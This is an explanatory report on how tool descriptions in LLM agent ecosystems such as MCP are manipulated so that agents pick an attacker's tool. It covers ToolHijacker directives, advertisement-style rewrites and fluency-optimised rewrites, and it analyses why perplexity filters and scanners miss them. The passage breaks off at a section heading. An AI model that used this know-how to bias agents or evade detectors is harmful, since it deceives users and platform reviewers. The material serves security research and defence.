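# Attack strength and stealth in manipulated tool descriptions

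## What makes a manipulated tool description strong, and what makes it stealthy?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out tasks by calling other software, known as tools, such as a weather service, a calendar or a database. To decide which tool to call, the agent relies on each tool's name and description, a short text in which the developer says what the tool does. It does not inspect the tool's code first. A developer can therefore word the description so that agents choose the tool over others that do the same job. Since 2024, security researchers have been testing how well this works and whether anyone notices.

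Most of these descriptions are written by developers the user doesn't know. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets an agent connect to third-party tools through a common interface. A developer packages one or more tools as an MCP server and lists it on a public platform, where users can install it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) counted dozens of such platforms in *MPMA*, some with more than 13,000 servers. Nobody has to vouch for the wording of the descriptions. In *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out that the description field is free text that the protocol does not validate and that is not visible to most monitoring systems.

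### From a request to a tool

An agent may have access to thousands of tools. ToolBench, a library that researchers use for testing, has 9,650 after duplicates are removed. Language models choose worse as the list of tools they are shown grows. In one test in *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026), accuracy without any attack fell from 81.7% with 10 tools to 62.5% with 40. Agents with large libraries therefore work in two steps, which *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes formally.

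The first step is retrieval. A search model turns the question about rain into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same for the text of every tool, and scores how close each tool's list is to the question's. The highest-scoring tools form a shortlist, which had five tools in most of the experiments by Shi and colleagues. For the rain question, the shortlist might include three weather services, a travel planner and a gardening app.

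The second step is selection. The agent's software assembles a prompt from an instruction to choose the most suitable tool, the user's question, the name and description of each shortlisted tool, and a closing instruction to answer with one name only. The language model returns a name, the software calls that tool, and the model writes its reply from the data the tool returns. In symbols, the search model computes a similarity Sim(f(q), g(d)) between the request q and each tool's text d, where f and g are the two encoders that produce the lists of numbers. It keeps the set D_k of the k highest-scoring texts, and the language model E then picks d* = E(q, D_k).

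Some agents skip the first step. In the MCP applications that Wang and colleagues studied, the model receives the names and descriptions of all the tools the user has installed and chooses among them directly, so an attacker only has to get the model to choose their tool.

When a system shortlists tools before a model selects one, different wording helps at each step. Shi and colleagues showed this by splitting one of their own manipulated descriptions into a functional part, which described what the tool does, and a directive, which told the model to choose the tool. They tested each part on 100 phrasings of a single task, with GPT-4o making the selection. With the functional part alone, the tool was shortlisted every time, but GPT-4o chose it for only 5% of requests. With the directive alone, the tool was shortlisted for 65% of requests and chosen for 63%, so GPT-4o chose it nearly every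 time it was shortlisted. With both parts, the figures were 100% and 99%.

That division does not always hold. In a second version of the attack, which adjusts the text token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), the directive alone reached the shortlist for 99% of requests but was chosen for only 16%. The researchers' explanation is that the tuning had added words from the task to the directive.

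### Biasing a choice and hiding a command

The manipulations compared here are meant to get a tool selected, and any harm comes afterwards. A developer can also hide a harmful command in a description, such as an instruction to open a private file and send its contents elsewhere. That is a different attack, which has little to do with the choice of tool and is not covered here.

The harm can be purely commercial. Wang and colleagues consider a provider who charges for each call or earns from advertising, and they estimate from their own projections that the unfair gain exceeds $200,000 a year for web search servers alone. The harm can also be more serious. Dai and colleagues stress that the agent sees only the message a tool returns, so a tool can deliver a correct weather forecast while doing something malicious in the background. In *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025),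 the attackers use the selected tool to collect users' personal data while the agent finishes its task as usual.

The literature has not settled on names for these attacks. Dai and colleagues distinguish "tool spoofing" from prompt injection, which is the planting of malicious instructions in text that a model will read. Shen and colleagues list preference manipulation and tool description poisoning as separate threats. But Wang and colleagues class their own attack as a specialised form of prompt injection, and Shi and colleagues use the term "prompt injection" in their title. It is simpler to classify attacks by their aim, so a directive to pick the tool counts as biasing the choice, even though it is phrased as a command.

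The distinction matters for defence because much of the software that scans tool descriptions for manipulation before an agent uses them was built to find hidden commands. A scanner that looks for attempts to steal files won't flag a flattering account of a weather service. Detectors built for prompt injection can also flag harmless text. When Dai and colleagues ran PromptLocate, a recent detector of injected prompts, on honest tool descriptions, it flagged every one. Honest descriptions are full of instruction-like wording because they explain when and how to use a tool.

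### Five manipulations

Five ways of biasing tool selection recur in researchers' comparisons. They differ in how hard the attacker pushes for the tool to be chosen and in what, if anything, the attacker does to keep the text unremarkable.

The crudest manipulation is an attention tag, which marks a passage as important. In *AgentDojo*, a 2024 benchmark, Debenedetti and colleagues placed malicious instructions between such markers. For their own comparison, Dai and colleagues instead put the markers around an otherwise unchanged, honest description. Their results for the tag therefore measure the effect of the label alone, not of the original attack.

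ToolHijacker (Shi et al., 2025) combines the functional text and directive described above. The attacker cannot query the real target, so they test the wording on a stand-in, called a surrogate model. In the first version, a language model writes and revises whole sentences. The second version works token by token and penalizes unreadable text.

GAPMA, an attack published by Wang and colleagues in May 2025, rewrites a tool description in the style of an advertisement. Its four variants are called authoritative, emotional, exaggerated and subliminal. A language model then produces variations over several rounds and keeps those it judges least suspicious, but this process doesn't check whether an agent would still choose the tool. The same paper includes a blunter attack that puts a superlative at the front of the tool's name or description. This attack worked very well, but Wang and colleagues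 thought it was too obvious to users.

AMA, by Mo and colleagues in 2025, changes a tool's name and parameter schema (the formal list of inputs the tool accepts) as well as its description. A language model proposes candidates in batches, and the attacker keeps those that a test agent picks most often, with a bonus for improvement over the previous round. The text must remain valid and meaningful, but Dai and colleagues observe that AMA has no explicit stealth objective beyond that.

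TSA, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2026, is the most recent of the five. It starts from the honest description of the tool it is meant to displace and rewrites it to be both fluent and likely to be selected by a surrogate agent. TSA measures fluency by perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns the text a high probability.

### How researchers measure strength and detection

These studies measure strength by the attack success rate, which is the share of test requests for which the agent picks the attacker's tool. If an agent receives 100 differently worded questions about the weather and picks the attacker's service for 60 of them, the rate is 60%. The retrieval hit rate is the share of requests for which the attacker's tool makes the shortlist. The success rate can't be higher than the hit rate, because the model can only choose tools on the shortlist.

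An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many honest tools could do the same job. In the basic tests by Dai and colleagues, the attacker's tool faces one honest tool that does the same job, alongside others that do not. An agent with no preference between two equally good tools would pick the attacker's about half the time, so a rate near 50% in these tests is weak evidence that the manipulation had any effect. If the shortlist held four equally good rivals, the agent would pick the attacker's tool about one time in five, and a 50% rate would be a considerable advantage.

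The size of the test also varies. Wang and colleagues used 10 requests per server, so one request changes the result by ten percentage points. Shi and colleagues used 100 requests for each of ten tasks on each of two tool libraries. Dai and colleagues held back three requests per tool in a collection of 144 tools.

Evaluating a detector takes two numbers. The miss rate is the share of manipulated descriptions that it passes as ordinary, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest ones that it flags. (Some papers report a detection rate, which is 100% minus the miss rate.) Both are needed because it is easy to bring either rate to zero by letting the other rise. For example, a detector that flags every description has a miss rate of zero. Even a low false alarm rate can be a burden when honest tools vastly outnumber manipulated ones. At 1%, a detector would flag about 97 of the 9,650 honest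 descriptions in ToolBench, among which Shi and colleagues had planted ten manipulated ones.

Miss rates can rest on far fewer samples than success rates, because success is measured per request and misses per description, and one description can serve a hundred requests. For each library, ToolHijacker's success rates are based on 1,000 requests and its miss rates on ten descriptions.

### Who reads a description, and what each reader notices

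Five readers may come across a description before the tool does any harm.

| Reader | When | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The registry's scanner | When a developer submits the tool, or at a later check | Does the text show signs of manipulation? |
| A human reviewer at the platform | Before or after the listing | Does this look like an honest tool? |
| The search model | At each request, where the agent uses retrieval | How close is this text to the request? |
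| The selecting model | At each request | Which of these tools fits best? |
| The user at an approval prompt | Just before the call | Should the agent go ahead? |

Only the scanner, the reviewer and the user can check a tool description for manipulation, but its wording also has to get past the search model and the selecting model, which simply retrieve and choose tools. Without its functional text, ToolHijacker's directive missed the shortlist for about a third of requests, without any guard intervening.

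Not every installation has all five. Many MCP clients, the programs through which an agent talks to its tools, ask the user to confirm a call. Cline, a coding assistant, shows the server name, the tool name and the description when it asks. Dai and colleagues argue that a directive stands out on such a screen because it is addressed to the agent and not to the user. This assumes that the user reads the screen. Shen and colleagues count approval dialogs among the surfaces open to attack, and their list of threats includes consent fatigue, the habit of clicking through prompts that come too often. The readers may also see different text, because an MCP server can change a description after a user has approved it, as Shi and colleagues note. The earlier check then applies only to the old wording.

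Stealth is how hard it is for one of these readers to tell a manipulated description from an ordinary one, and a description that is stealthy to one reader can be obvious to another. Dai and colleagues tested the same descriptions on several detectors. Three scanners that combine keyword rules with other checks flagged every description that contained the attention tag. A detector from the GAPMA paper, which asks a language model to look for suspicious intent, flagged about 4% of them. Both results make sense, because the tag is the kind of string that a keyword rule matches, and the words inside it were an honest description with no bad intent to find.

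The pattern reversed with ToolHijacker. The same three scanners let almost all of its descriptions through, while a second detector based on a language model caught 85% of them. This second detector also flagged 90% of the tagged descriptions that the first language-model detector had passed, so it is too broad to say that the tag fools language models and the directive fools keyword rules. The two detectors differed in what they asked their language model to look for.

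A description that a language model passes may still look odd to a person, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues had five language models and three human annotators judge their descriptions, and rightly reported the two sets of verdicts separately.

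## Why would strength and stealth pull against each other?

An attacker who wants agents to choose a tool, and wants nobody to notice why, has two aims. Dai and colleagues write them as one optimisation problem, with success as the quantity to maximise and stealth as a limit on the text:

maximise, over d_t, the average over q ∼ Q of [ M(q, {d_1, …, d_{n−1}} ∪ {d_t}) = d_t ]

subject to Δ(d_t, d_b) ≤ η, where d_t = Φ(d_b)

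Here d_b is the attacker's original, honest description, Φ is the procedure that rewrites it, and d_t is the manipulated result. Each q is a request drawn from Q, the range of ways users might phrase the same task. M is the model that selects a tool. Given the request, the attacker's description and the descriptions d_1 to d_{n−1} of the other tools, it returns one of the descriptions. The statement in square brackets counts as 1 when M returns d_t and 0 otherwise, so its average over requests is the attack success rate. Δ measures how far two texts differ in meaning, and η, a small non-negative number, is the largest difference the attacker will accept.

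Δ compares meanings, so it could miss changes that an observer would notice. A directive leaves the description of what the tool does intact, so Δ could be small even though a reviewer would spot the directive at once. TSA also does not enforce the limit. Its search gives the rewriting model each candidate's perplexity and asks for lower values, which steers the text towards fluency without a fixed cut-off.

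ToolHijacker's main objective is to maximise the share of practice requests for which the surrogate picks the tool, with no stealth limit. In Shi and colleagues' token-by-token version, the attacker sets how heavily a penalty for unreadable text counts. The penalty lets the attacker keep an awkward phrase if it wins enough extra selections, whereas a limit would rule the phrase out regardless of how many it won.

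### A tradeoff that holds by definition

Let S(η) be the highest success rate that any description within the limit η can reach. Every description that passes a strict limit also passes a looser one, so loosening the limit cannot lower the highest success rate. In symbols, if η₁ < η₂, then S(η₁) ≤ S(η₂).

This weak tradeoff holds for any selecting model and any measure of stealth, so no experiment can overturn it. It is also nearly uninformative, because the loss can be zero. In a steep tradeoff, tightening the limit slightly greatly reduces the attacker's success, and only measurement can show whether that happens. Dai and colleagues make a claim about steepness, which could be false, when they write that strength and stealth involve a tradeoff and that earlier attacks typically achieve only one of them.

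Four invented descriptions of a weather tool illustrate the difference. The tool competes with one equally good tool that is described honestly, and a reviewer scores each description for suspicion from 0 to 10. This score replaces Δ.

| Invented description | Success rate | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain account | 50% | 1 |
| Plain account with details of coverage | 75% | 3 |
| Advertisement full of superlatives | 70% | 5 |
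| Plain account with a directive | 90% | 8 |

With a limit of 10, the attacker uses the directive and gets 90%. A limit of 6 rules out the directive, and the best remaining choice is the detailed account at 75%. Lowering the limit to 4 also rules out the advertisement, but the attacker still gets 75% because the detailed account was already better. At a limit of 2, only the plain account is left, and the attacker gets 50%, the rate of an agent with no preference.

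If only the detailed account's success rate changed, to 89%, a reviewer who caught every directive would lower the attacker's best rate by just one point. If it changed to 55% instead, the best rate would fall from 90% to 70%, then to 55% and 50%. The inequality holds in every version, but the defender's prospects depend on how strong the best unsuspicious description is, which the definition does not determine. They also depend on the observer, since a keyword scanner would score the same four texts differently.

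### How a limit can raise measured success

S(η) is the best that any description could do, but attackers never learn its value. They search by trial and error and can stop far short of it. In Dai and colleagues' ablation of TSA, a bare version that only kept rephrasing the description reached 40%, compared with 88.65% for the full version. A gap that large from search quality alone could easily hide the strength lost to a stealth constraint.

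Shi and colleagues note that the space of possible texts contains many local optima, which are wordings that no small change improves, although a very different wording would do better. An attacker who revises the invented advertisement a few words at a time might get stuck at a success rate of 70%. A limit of 4 would force them to abandon it, and they might then find the detailed account, which has a success rate of 75%. The limit would then have raised the measured success rate even though it permits fewer texts.

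Something like this may happen in TSA. Dai and colleagues found that attack success improved when the search ran longer before stopping. When it stopped early, a detector based on a language model flagged 54% of the descriptions, and they concluded that stealth also needed the extra rounds. The 54% is hard to interpret, though, because the paper lists the same early-stopping rule among its main settings, and the detector flagged none of TSA's descriptions in the main results.

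A second reason is that the attacker maximises success on a surrogate model but needs success on the target, and a wording may work on the surrogate only because of a quirk of that model. On one task, text that Shi and colleagues tuned token by token on Llama-2-7B succeeded for 100% of requests on that model and 34% on Llama-3-70B. Whole sentences tuned on the same surrogate succeeded for at least 70% of requests on each of eight target models. A fluency requirement may help the attack work on the target by excluding wordings that depend on a quirk.

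The evidence for that is only suggestive, because the two versions differ in more than readability. Token-by-token tuning on a different surrogate, Llama-3-8B, gave at least 82% on every target. Readable text can also fail to transfer to other models. In tests by Dai and colleagues, ToolHijacker's sentences scored 75% on the surrogate and 43% on one unseen model, but 81% on GPT-5.

So if a constrained attack beats an unconstrained one, the weak tradeoff still holds, and the unconstrained search missed a stronger attack. The cleanest test is to remove the fluency term from one search and keep everything else the same. Comparisons between different attacks are harder to interpret. GAPMA's text is inconspicuous and weak, but its search doesn't optimize for attack success, so the weakness may have nothing to do with stealth.

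### The case that strong text must be conspicuous

One argument for a steep tradeoff is that hard optimisation leaves traces that ordinary text lacks, and a detector can look for them. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a tool's name and description based on how often an agent chose the tool. Their formal objective contains no stealth limit, although they asked the model for plausible wording. The rewritten descriptions had lower perplexity on average than honest ones, so a filter for strange text would have been little use. But they were typically much longer, and length and perplexity together largely separated manipulated descriptions from honest ones.

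The artefact was now the description's length rather than its fluency. An attacker can avoid this too, since Shi and colleagues report that ToolHijacker's descriptions are about as short as honest ones. But the directive in those descriptions is still easy to see. Dai and colleagues argue that this is inherent in the method, which mostly refines the directive and so never produces a description without one.

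The other argument is that directives are rare in honest descriptions, because honest developers have less reason than attackers to order a model to prefer their tool. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classified the descriptions of 1,856 MCP tools and found that 65.19% state only the tool's basic function. Among such descriptions, a sentence telling the model to choose the tool should stand out. The figure supports the argument only indirectly, since the classification is based on how much guidance a description contains, not whom it addresses.

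If both arguments are right, making an attack stronger also makes it easier to detect. GPT-4o rarely chose ToolHijacker's sentence-based text without its directive, and a reviewer would notice that directive.

### The case that it need not be

The selecting model learned from text people wrote, so it should respond to what persuades in ordinary prose, such as relevance, detail and signs of quality. An attacker may therefore not need strange strings or commands. ToolTweak's plausible wording raised the selection rate on DeepSeek from 20% to 82% in a test with five tools that could do the same job.

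There are also many ways to describe the same tool, and if the model's preferences among them are erratic, it may select some harmless-looking version very often. Sneh and colleagues found very different selection rates for two tools that were identical except for the final digit of their names. A reviewer would be unlikely to report such a small difference. But a search may not find a strong, ordinary description even if one exists, and rewording alone may achieve little. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote descriptions in a more professional or a more casual tone. Across ten models, agents used the tools with rewritten descriptions in about 47% of tests and the originals in about 44%.

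Finally, honest developers also promote their tools in descriptions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises developers not to publish aspirational descriptions that overstate what a tool can do. Sneh and colleagues compare the effect of persuasive naming to search engine optimisation, the practice of wording web pages so that they rank higher. Even usage examples, which MCP's guidance recommends and no reviewer could reasonably object to, can bias a model's choice of tool. Faghih and colleagues found that adding them raised a tool's use relative to the original by 13% on GPT-4.1 and 60% on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

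This last argument is weaker if most descriptions are as plain as the survey of 1,856 tools suggests. A platform could then treat any advertising as unusual, though this would annoy developers who advertise honestly.

### What blunt wording adds

Faghih and colleagues come close to measuring the trade-off between strength and stealth directly. They showed a model two copies of the same tool, one with its original description and one with an added sentence, and counted how often the model correctly called each one. It could call both. Models favour whichever tool comes first, so the researchers ran each of 258 cases in both orders. The table arranges four of their conditions from least to most conspicuous. This order is a judgement, as they did not measure conspicuousness. The first row averages their results for two identical descriptions.

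| Added sentence | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% / 46.9% | 38.4% / 38.4% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| Superlative | 79.5% / 18.0% | 58.1% / 18.2% |
| Superlative and directive | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, an attacker who uses the maintenance claim instead of the bluntest wording loses 19 points of usage. The attacker loses nothing on GPT-4.1, because there the directive takes calls away from the rival tool without bringing the edited tool any more. This is partly because GPT-4.1 made a correct call in only about 80% of tests, and the edited tool already received nearly all of those calls with the maintenance claim.

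The ceiling matters because competing tools may also have promotional descriptions in practice. When Faghih and colleagues tested a tool with assertive wording against one that claimed active maintenance, the ten models used the assertive one in 77.2% of tests and the other in 15.0%. Restrained wording reduces a tool's use only slightly when the competitor's description is plain, but greatly when it is assertive.

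Sneh and colleagues' results also vary by model. They compared ToolTweak with a fixed, bluntly persuasive passage added to the original description. The blunt passage scored higher on five of six models, averaging 65% to ToolTweak's 56%. Much of that gap comes from Grok 3 Mini, where the scores were 89.5% and 50.7%. Without it, the averages are 60% and 57%. The comparison slightly favors ToolTweak, because they report its best round for each tool and it could change the tool's name as well as the description.

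### What each case predicts

If strong text must be conspicuous, S(η) should drop sharply once the limit excludes directives and superlatives. Success and detection should also rise together across attacks. An attacker who removes one artefact should either get the tool selected less often or leave another artefact, so a detector that combines several signals should keep working as attacks improve.

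If strong text can look ordinary, the curve should stay fairly flat until the limit requires a near copy of an honest description. Some attacks should be both strong and hard to notice, and better searches should find more of them. Detectors should also have trouble with false alarms, because any rule strict enough to catch the manipulated text would catch honest advertising too.

A high miss rate alone fits either case, since the detector may be checking for the wrong thing, as the GAPMA detector was with the attention tag. It would be more telling if a range of well-designed detectors could lower their miss rates on strong descriptions only by flagging more of the honest ones.

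## Do perplexity filters catch manipulated descriptions?

A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It is one of the simplest checks a platform can run on a tool description, since it requires only a language model and some unmanipulated descriptions for comparison, with no list of forbidden words or examples of attacks. Researchers proposed such filters for chatbots in 2023, when attacks looked like random characters, and the filters caught nearly all of them. They do much worse on manipulated tool descriptions, most of which are ordinary English.

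### How the score works

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually follows had a probability of 5%, its negative log-probability is about 3.0 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.25%, it is about 6.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of these values over the whole text:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

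Here T is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. A perplexity of 40 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity is based on an average over all tokens, so a long description can hide a short odd passage. Suppose 15 ordinary tokens have an average negative log-probability of 3.0, and five strange ones in a row average 6.0. The overall average is (15 × 3.0 + 5 × 6.0) / 20 = 3.75, which gives a perplexity of about 42.5, compared with about 20 for the ordinary tokens alone. With 95 ordinary tokens instead of 15, the same five strange tokens would raise the perplexity only from about 20 to 23.

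The windowed version of the filter deals with this by scoring short stretches separately and keeping the highest result:

PPL_W(x) = max over windows w of exp( −(1/|w|) · Σ_{t in w} log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

With a five-token window, the strange passage scores exp(6.0), or about 403, however long the rest of the description is. A ten-token window would also include at least five ordinary tokens and would score about 90. The window therefore has to suit the length of the passage, which the defender doesn't know in advance. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried several window lengths on strings of 5, 10 and 20 tokens. They found that the catch rate depended heavily on both lengths and that ten-token windows worked best on average.

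Both versions measure how surprising the words are, which is only loosely related to what they mean. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with scores from GPT-2, a small 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still often use to measure perplexity. "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the score only to 237, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. The paper warns against using perplexity to judge whether a reader would notice a change.

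Perplexity scores also depend on the model that computes them. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that scores from different language models are not comparable, so a platform that replaces its scoring model has to set its threshold again.

### Setting the threshold

Defenders usually choose a threshold from honest texts alone, by scoring a sample and deciding what share of it the filter may flag. Shi and colleagues took 100 clean samples from each tool library and set the threshold to keep the false alarm rate within a limit (their example is 1%). *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of text tuned to please automated judges, allowed 5%. Jain and colleagues allowed none, setting the threshold at the highest perplexity in their reference set.

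With 100 samples and a limit of 1%, the filter can flag at most one sample, so the threshold depends on the two texts with the highest perplexity. Another 100 samples from the same library could give a quite different threshold.

This procedure controls the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. If a filter's score carried no information about manipulation, manipulated and honest descriptions would have the same distribution of scores, and a filter with a 1% false alarm limit would miss about 99% of the manipulated ones.

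A perplexity threshold controls the false alarm rate only for texts that resemble the sample used to set it. Jain and colleagues set their threshold on a collection of harmful requests, then ran the filter on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test set. Averaged over five models, the whole-text filter flagged about 6% of these harmless prompts and the windowed filter about 9%. The highest rates on any single model were 11% and 16%, respectively. They considered dropping one in ten ordinary requests untenable and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

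*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) similarly found that perplexity varied so much between texts that any single threshold would produce many false alarms or many misses. The paper recommends the filter only in combination with other defences. Tool libraries probably have the same problem, because they mix plain descriptions, such as that of a weather service, with descriptions of database tools that are full of command names.

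A windowed filter is also more likely to flag long texts, since a single high-perplexity window is enough to trigger it. An honest developer's thorough description is therefore more likely to be flagged than a one-sentence description, unless the threshold accounts for length.

### From unreadable strings to readable text

These filters were a response to attacks that add a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request so that a chatbot will answer it. An automated search built each string token by token, and the results were mostly gibberish. Jain and colleagues tested 20-token strings on five models. The whole-text filter let through at most 1% of them on any model, and the windowed filter let through none.

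Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that prompts with such strings had exceedingly high perplexity under GPT-2. They also tested a broad range of ordinary prompts and concluded that false alarms were a problem. According to Shi and colleagues, they addressed this with a classifier that considers both the length and the perplexity of a text.

Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and searches for attack strings that also have low perplexity. Almost all of these strings could pass the whole-text filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and requiring low perplexity made the attack much weaker. They concluded that the filter was difficult to evade with the search methods then available, but left open whether better methods would make it easier.

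Attackers got around perplexity filters by producing readable text from the start. According to the N-gram paper, many chatbot attacks produced fluent text by 2024, and perplexity filters had made low perplexity "a de facto constraint" on attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* examined an automated attack called BEAST on two tasks. BEAST raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 texts and the maximum perplexity of only two.

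The clearest comparison comes from *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tested a perplexity filter on emails containing instructions meant to mislead Google's Gemini models. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that used unreadable text but poorly against one that used readable text. Readability is the most likely reason for the difference, because the defence, models and setting were the same.

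Researchers have since refined the method. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* looks for surprising tokens in context, which helps locate a suspicious passage in a longer prompt. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) applies perplexity to computer logs. It gives a model trained on normal logs earlier entries as context and flags any entry whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

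A platform could do something similar with a model trained on honest tool descriptions. Such a model would assign lower perplexity to technical wording, which should reduce false alarms. But the log study explicitly assumes that attacks differ from normal entries in vocabulary, syntax or the way one entry follows another. An attacker who rewrites an honest description in fluent English is trying to remove the differences in vocabulary and syntax.

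### ToolHijacker against two filters

Shi and colleagues tested both filters on tool descriptions using two libraries, MetaTool with 199 honest tools and ToolBench with 9,650. They tested both versions of their ToolHijacker attack, one that revises whole sentences and one that works token by token. They used windows of five tokens for MetaTool and ten for ToolBench, to suit the length of the honest descriptions.

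The first version of their paper has seven target tasks per library, so each version of the attack has seven manipulated descriptions. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the paper reports.

| Library and attack | Missed by whole-text filter | Missed by windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| MetaTool, sentence-level | 7 of 7 (100%) | 6 of 7 (85.71%) |
| MetaTool, token-level | 7 of 7 (100%) | 4 of 7 (57.14%) |
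| ToolBench, sentence-level | 7 of 7 (100%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| ToolBench, token-level | 6 of 7 (85.71%) | 5 of 7 (71.43%) |

| Library | Honest tools flagged by whole-text filter | Honest tools flagged by windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| MetaTool | 2 of 199 (1.01%) | 0 of 199 (0%) |
| ToolBench | 82 of 9,650 (0.85%) | 289 of 9,650 (2.99%) |

Across both libraries, the whole-text filter caught one of 28 manipulated descriptions and the windowed filter caught six.

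The final version, published at the NDSS security conference in 2026, increased the number of manipulated descriptions to ten per library, and its results support the same conclusion. The whole-text filter missed 90% of the token-level descriptions, and the windowed filter also missed most of them. The whole-text filter flagged fewer than 1% of honest descriptions.

The miss rates are imprecise because they are based on only seven descriptions, so one more catch would change a rate by 14 percentage points. A filter that catches a third of such descriptions on average would still miss all seven about 6% of the time, so a 100% miss rate here doesn't show that the filter never works. The descriptions also all come from one attack, and another method might produce descriptions that are easier or harder to catch.

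On ToolBench, a filter that flagged descriptions at random, with the same 0.85% false alarm rate as the whole-text filter, would catch at least one of seven manipulated descriptions about 6% of the time. The whole-text filter's only catch is therefore weak evidence that it can detect manipulation.

The windowed filter does better on token-level descriptions, though it still misses most of them. On ToolBench it caught two of seven, which a filter flagging 2.99% of descriptions at random would match less than 2% of the time. On MetaTool it caught three of seven without flagging any honest tools.

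The false alarm rates on ToolBench are based on thousands of descriptions and are much more reliable. They are also more discouraging for anyone who has to review the alarms. With the seven token-level descriptions in the library, the whole-text filter would raise 83 alarms, one of them justified, and the windowed filter would raise 291, two of them justified. With the sentence-level descriptions, the whole-text filter would raise 82 alarms and the windowed filter 289, all of them false.

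The results look better on MetaTool, but the false alarm rates are less informative. The researchers drew 100 clean samples from a library with only 199 honest tools, so they probably set the filter's threshold using about half of the honest tools they later tested it on. A platform that receives new tools every day wouldn't have that advantage.

A looser threshold would not help much either. It would catch more manipulated descriptions but also flag many honest tools. That might be acceptable if a second automated check handled the flagged tools, which is how Jain and colleagues thought perplexity filters could be useful, but it would be a poor use of human reviewers.

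### Why token-level edits get caught more often

The windowed filter caught five of the 14 token-level descriptions and one of the 14 sentence-level ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this difference to the token-level search replacing single tokens, which can make a sentence less readable, while the sentence-level search revises whole sentences and keeps them coherent.

Token-level manipulation can raise perplexity in two ways. A token that the search chose to improve the attack may not fit the words before it, so it gets a low probability. It can also make the next few tokens harder to predict, because the model predicts each token from all the text before it. Together, these effects produce a short run of high perplexity, which a window can isolate but an average over the whole text dilutes. This is consistent with the whole-text filter catching only one token-level description.

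In the sentence-level version, a language model writes the text by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability. Another model trained on similar text will usually assign them high probability too, so the text has low perplexity even if the attacker doesn't aim for it.

The counts support this explanation only modestly. If six catches were distributed at random across two groups of 14, the token-level group would have five or more about 8% of the time. But the mechanism is plausible, and the same pattern appeared in the Gemini tests, which used a different setting.

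ToolHijacker's token-level text is also far less strange than the strings from 2023, which explains why most of it passes perplexity filters. Its search starts from a readable sentence for the functional part of the description and penalizes unreadable text. The search that produced the standard 2023 strings did neither.

Shi and colleagues also attribute their descriptions' low perplexity to a close match with the target task. That match matters for retrieval, but it explains low perplexity less convincingly. The filters score each description without the user's request, so a close match could only help indirectly, for instance by keeping the description on a single topic.

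The directive gets through because an instruction to choose a particular tool uses common words in a common order, and a language model can easily predict most of them. The filter measures only whether the wording is unusual, so it is badly suited to detecting the directive, which is ToolHijacker's most conspicuous feature.

### When the alarm points the wrong way

A filter that flags high perplexity works only if manipulated text is more surprising than honest text. With TSA, the attack by Dai and colleagues, the opposite may be true. Their paper lists four candidate descriptions with their GPT-2 perplexities. The two that got the attacker's tool selected score 23.04 and 30.35, and the two that failed score 61.53 and 73.53. Any threshold between 31 and 61 would flag both failures and let both successes through.

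Dai and colleagues included these four descriptions to illustrate the kind of feedback that TSA gives its rewriting model, so they can't show how often successful descriptions have lower perplexity than failed ones. The descriptions also differ in content, so they can't show that low perplexity makes an agent more likely to choose a tool.

TSA's search method gives a better reason to expect low perplexity scores. It further revises candidates whose perplexity is higher than that of the original honest description, then keeps the successful candidate with the lowest perplexity. A threshold based on honest descriptions will seldom catch text with lower perplexity than theirs. ToolTweak's descriptions also had lower perplexity than honest ones, on average.

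Dai and colleagues used perplexity only on the attacker's side and did not test a perplexity filter as a detector, so TSA's miss rate against one is unknown. A filter might do somewhat better than TSA's design suggests. TSA lowers the perplexity of the whole text, which could leave a surprising stretch for a windowed filter to find. It also measures perplexity with GPT-2, while a platform might use another model. Neither difference seems likely to help a filter much against text that reads smoothly throughout, but only a test could show how much.

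Perplexity filters can also flag honest developers' descriptions, because product names, abbreviations, parameter names and typing errors can all raise perplexity. A developer whose tool is flagged could have a language model smooth out the wording, and the description would then probably pass. ToolHijacker's sentence-level descriptions pass for the same reason.

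## Do scanners and language-model reviewers catch what perplexity misses?

A perplexity filter misses an order to choose a particular tool because the order uses ordinary words. Platforms can choose among several kinds of detector that consider what the words mean. These should do better, and some do catch ToolHijacker's directives. But results vary greatly with what the detector compares the text to, and few evaluations measure how often it flags legitimate tools.

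### Rules, classifiers and judges

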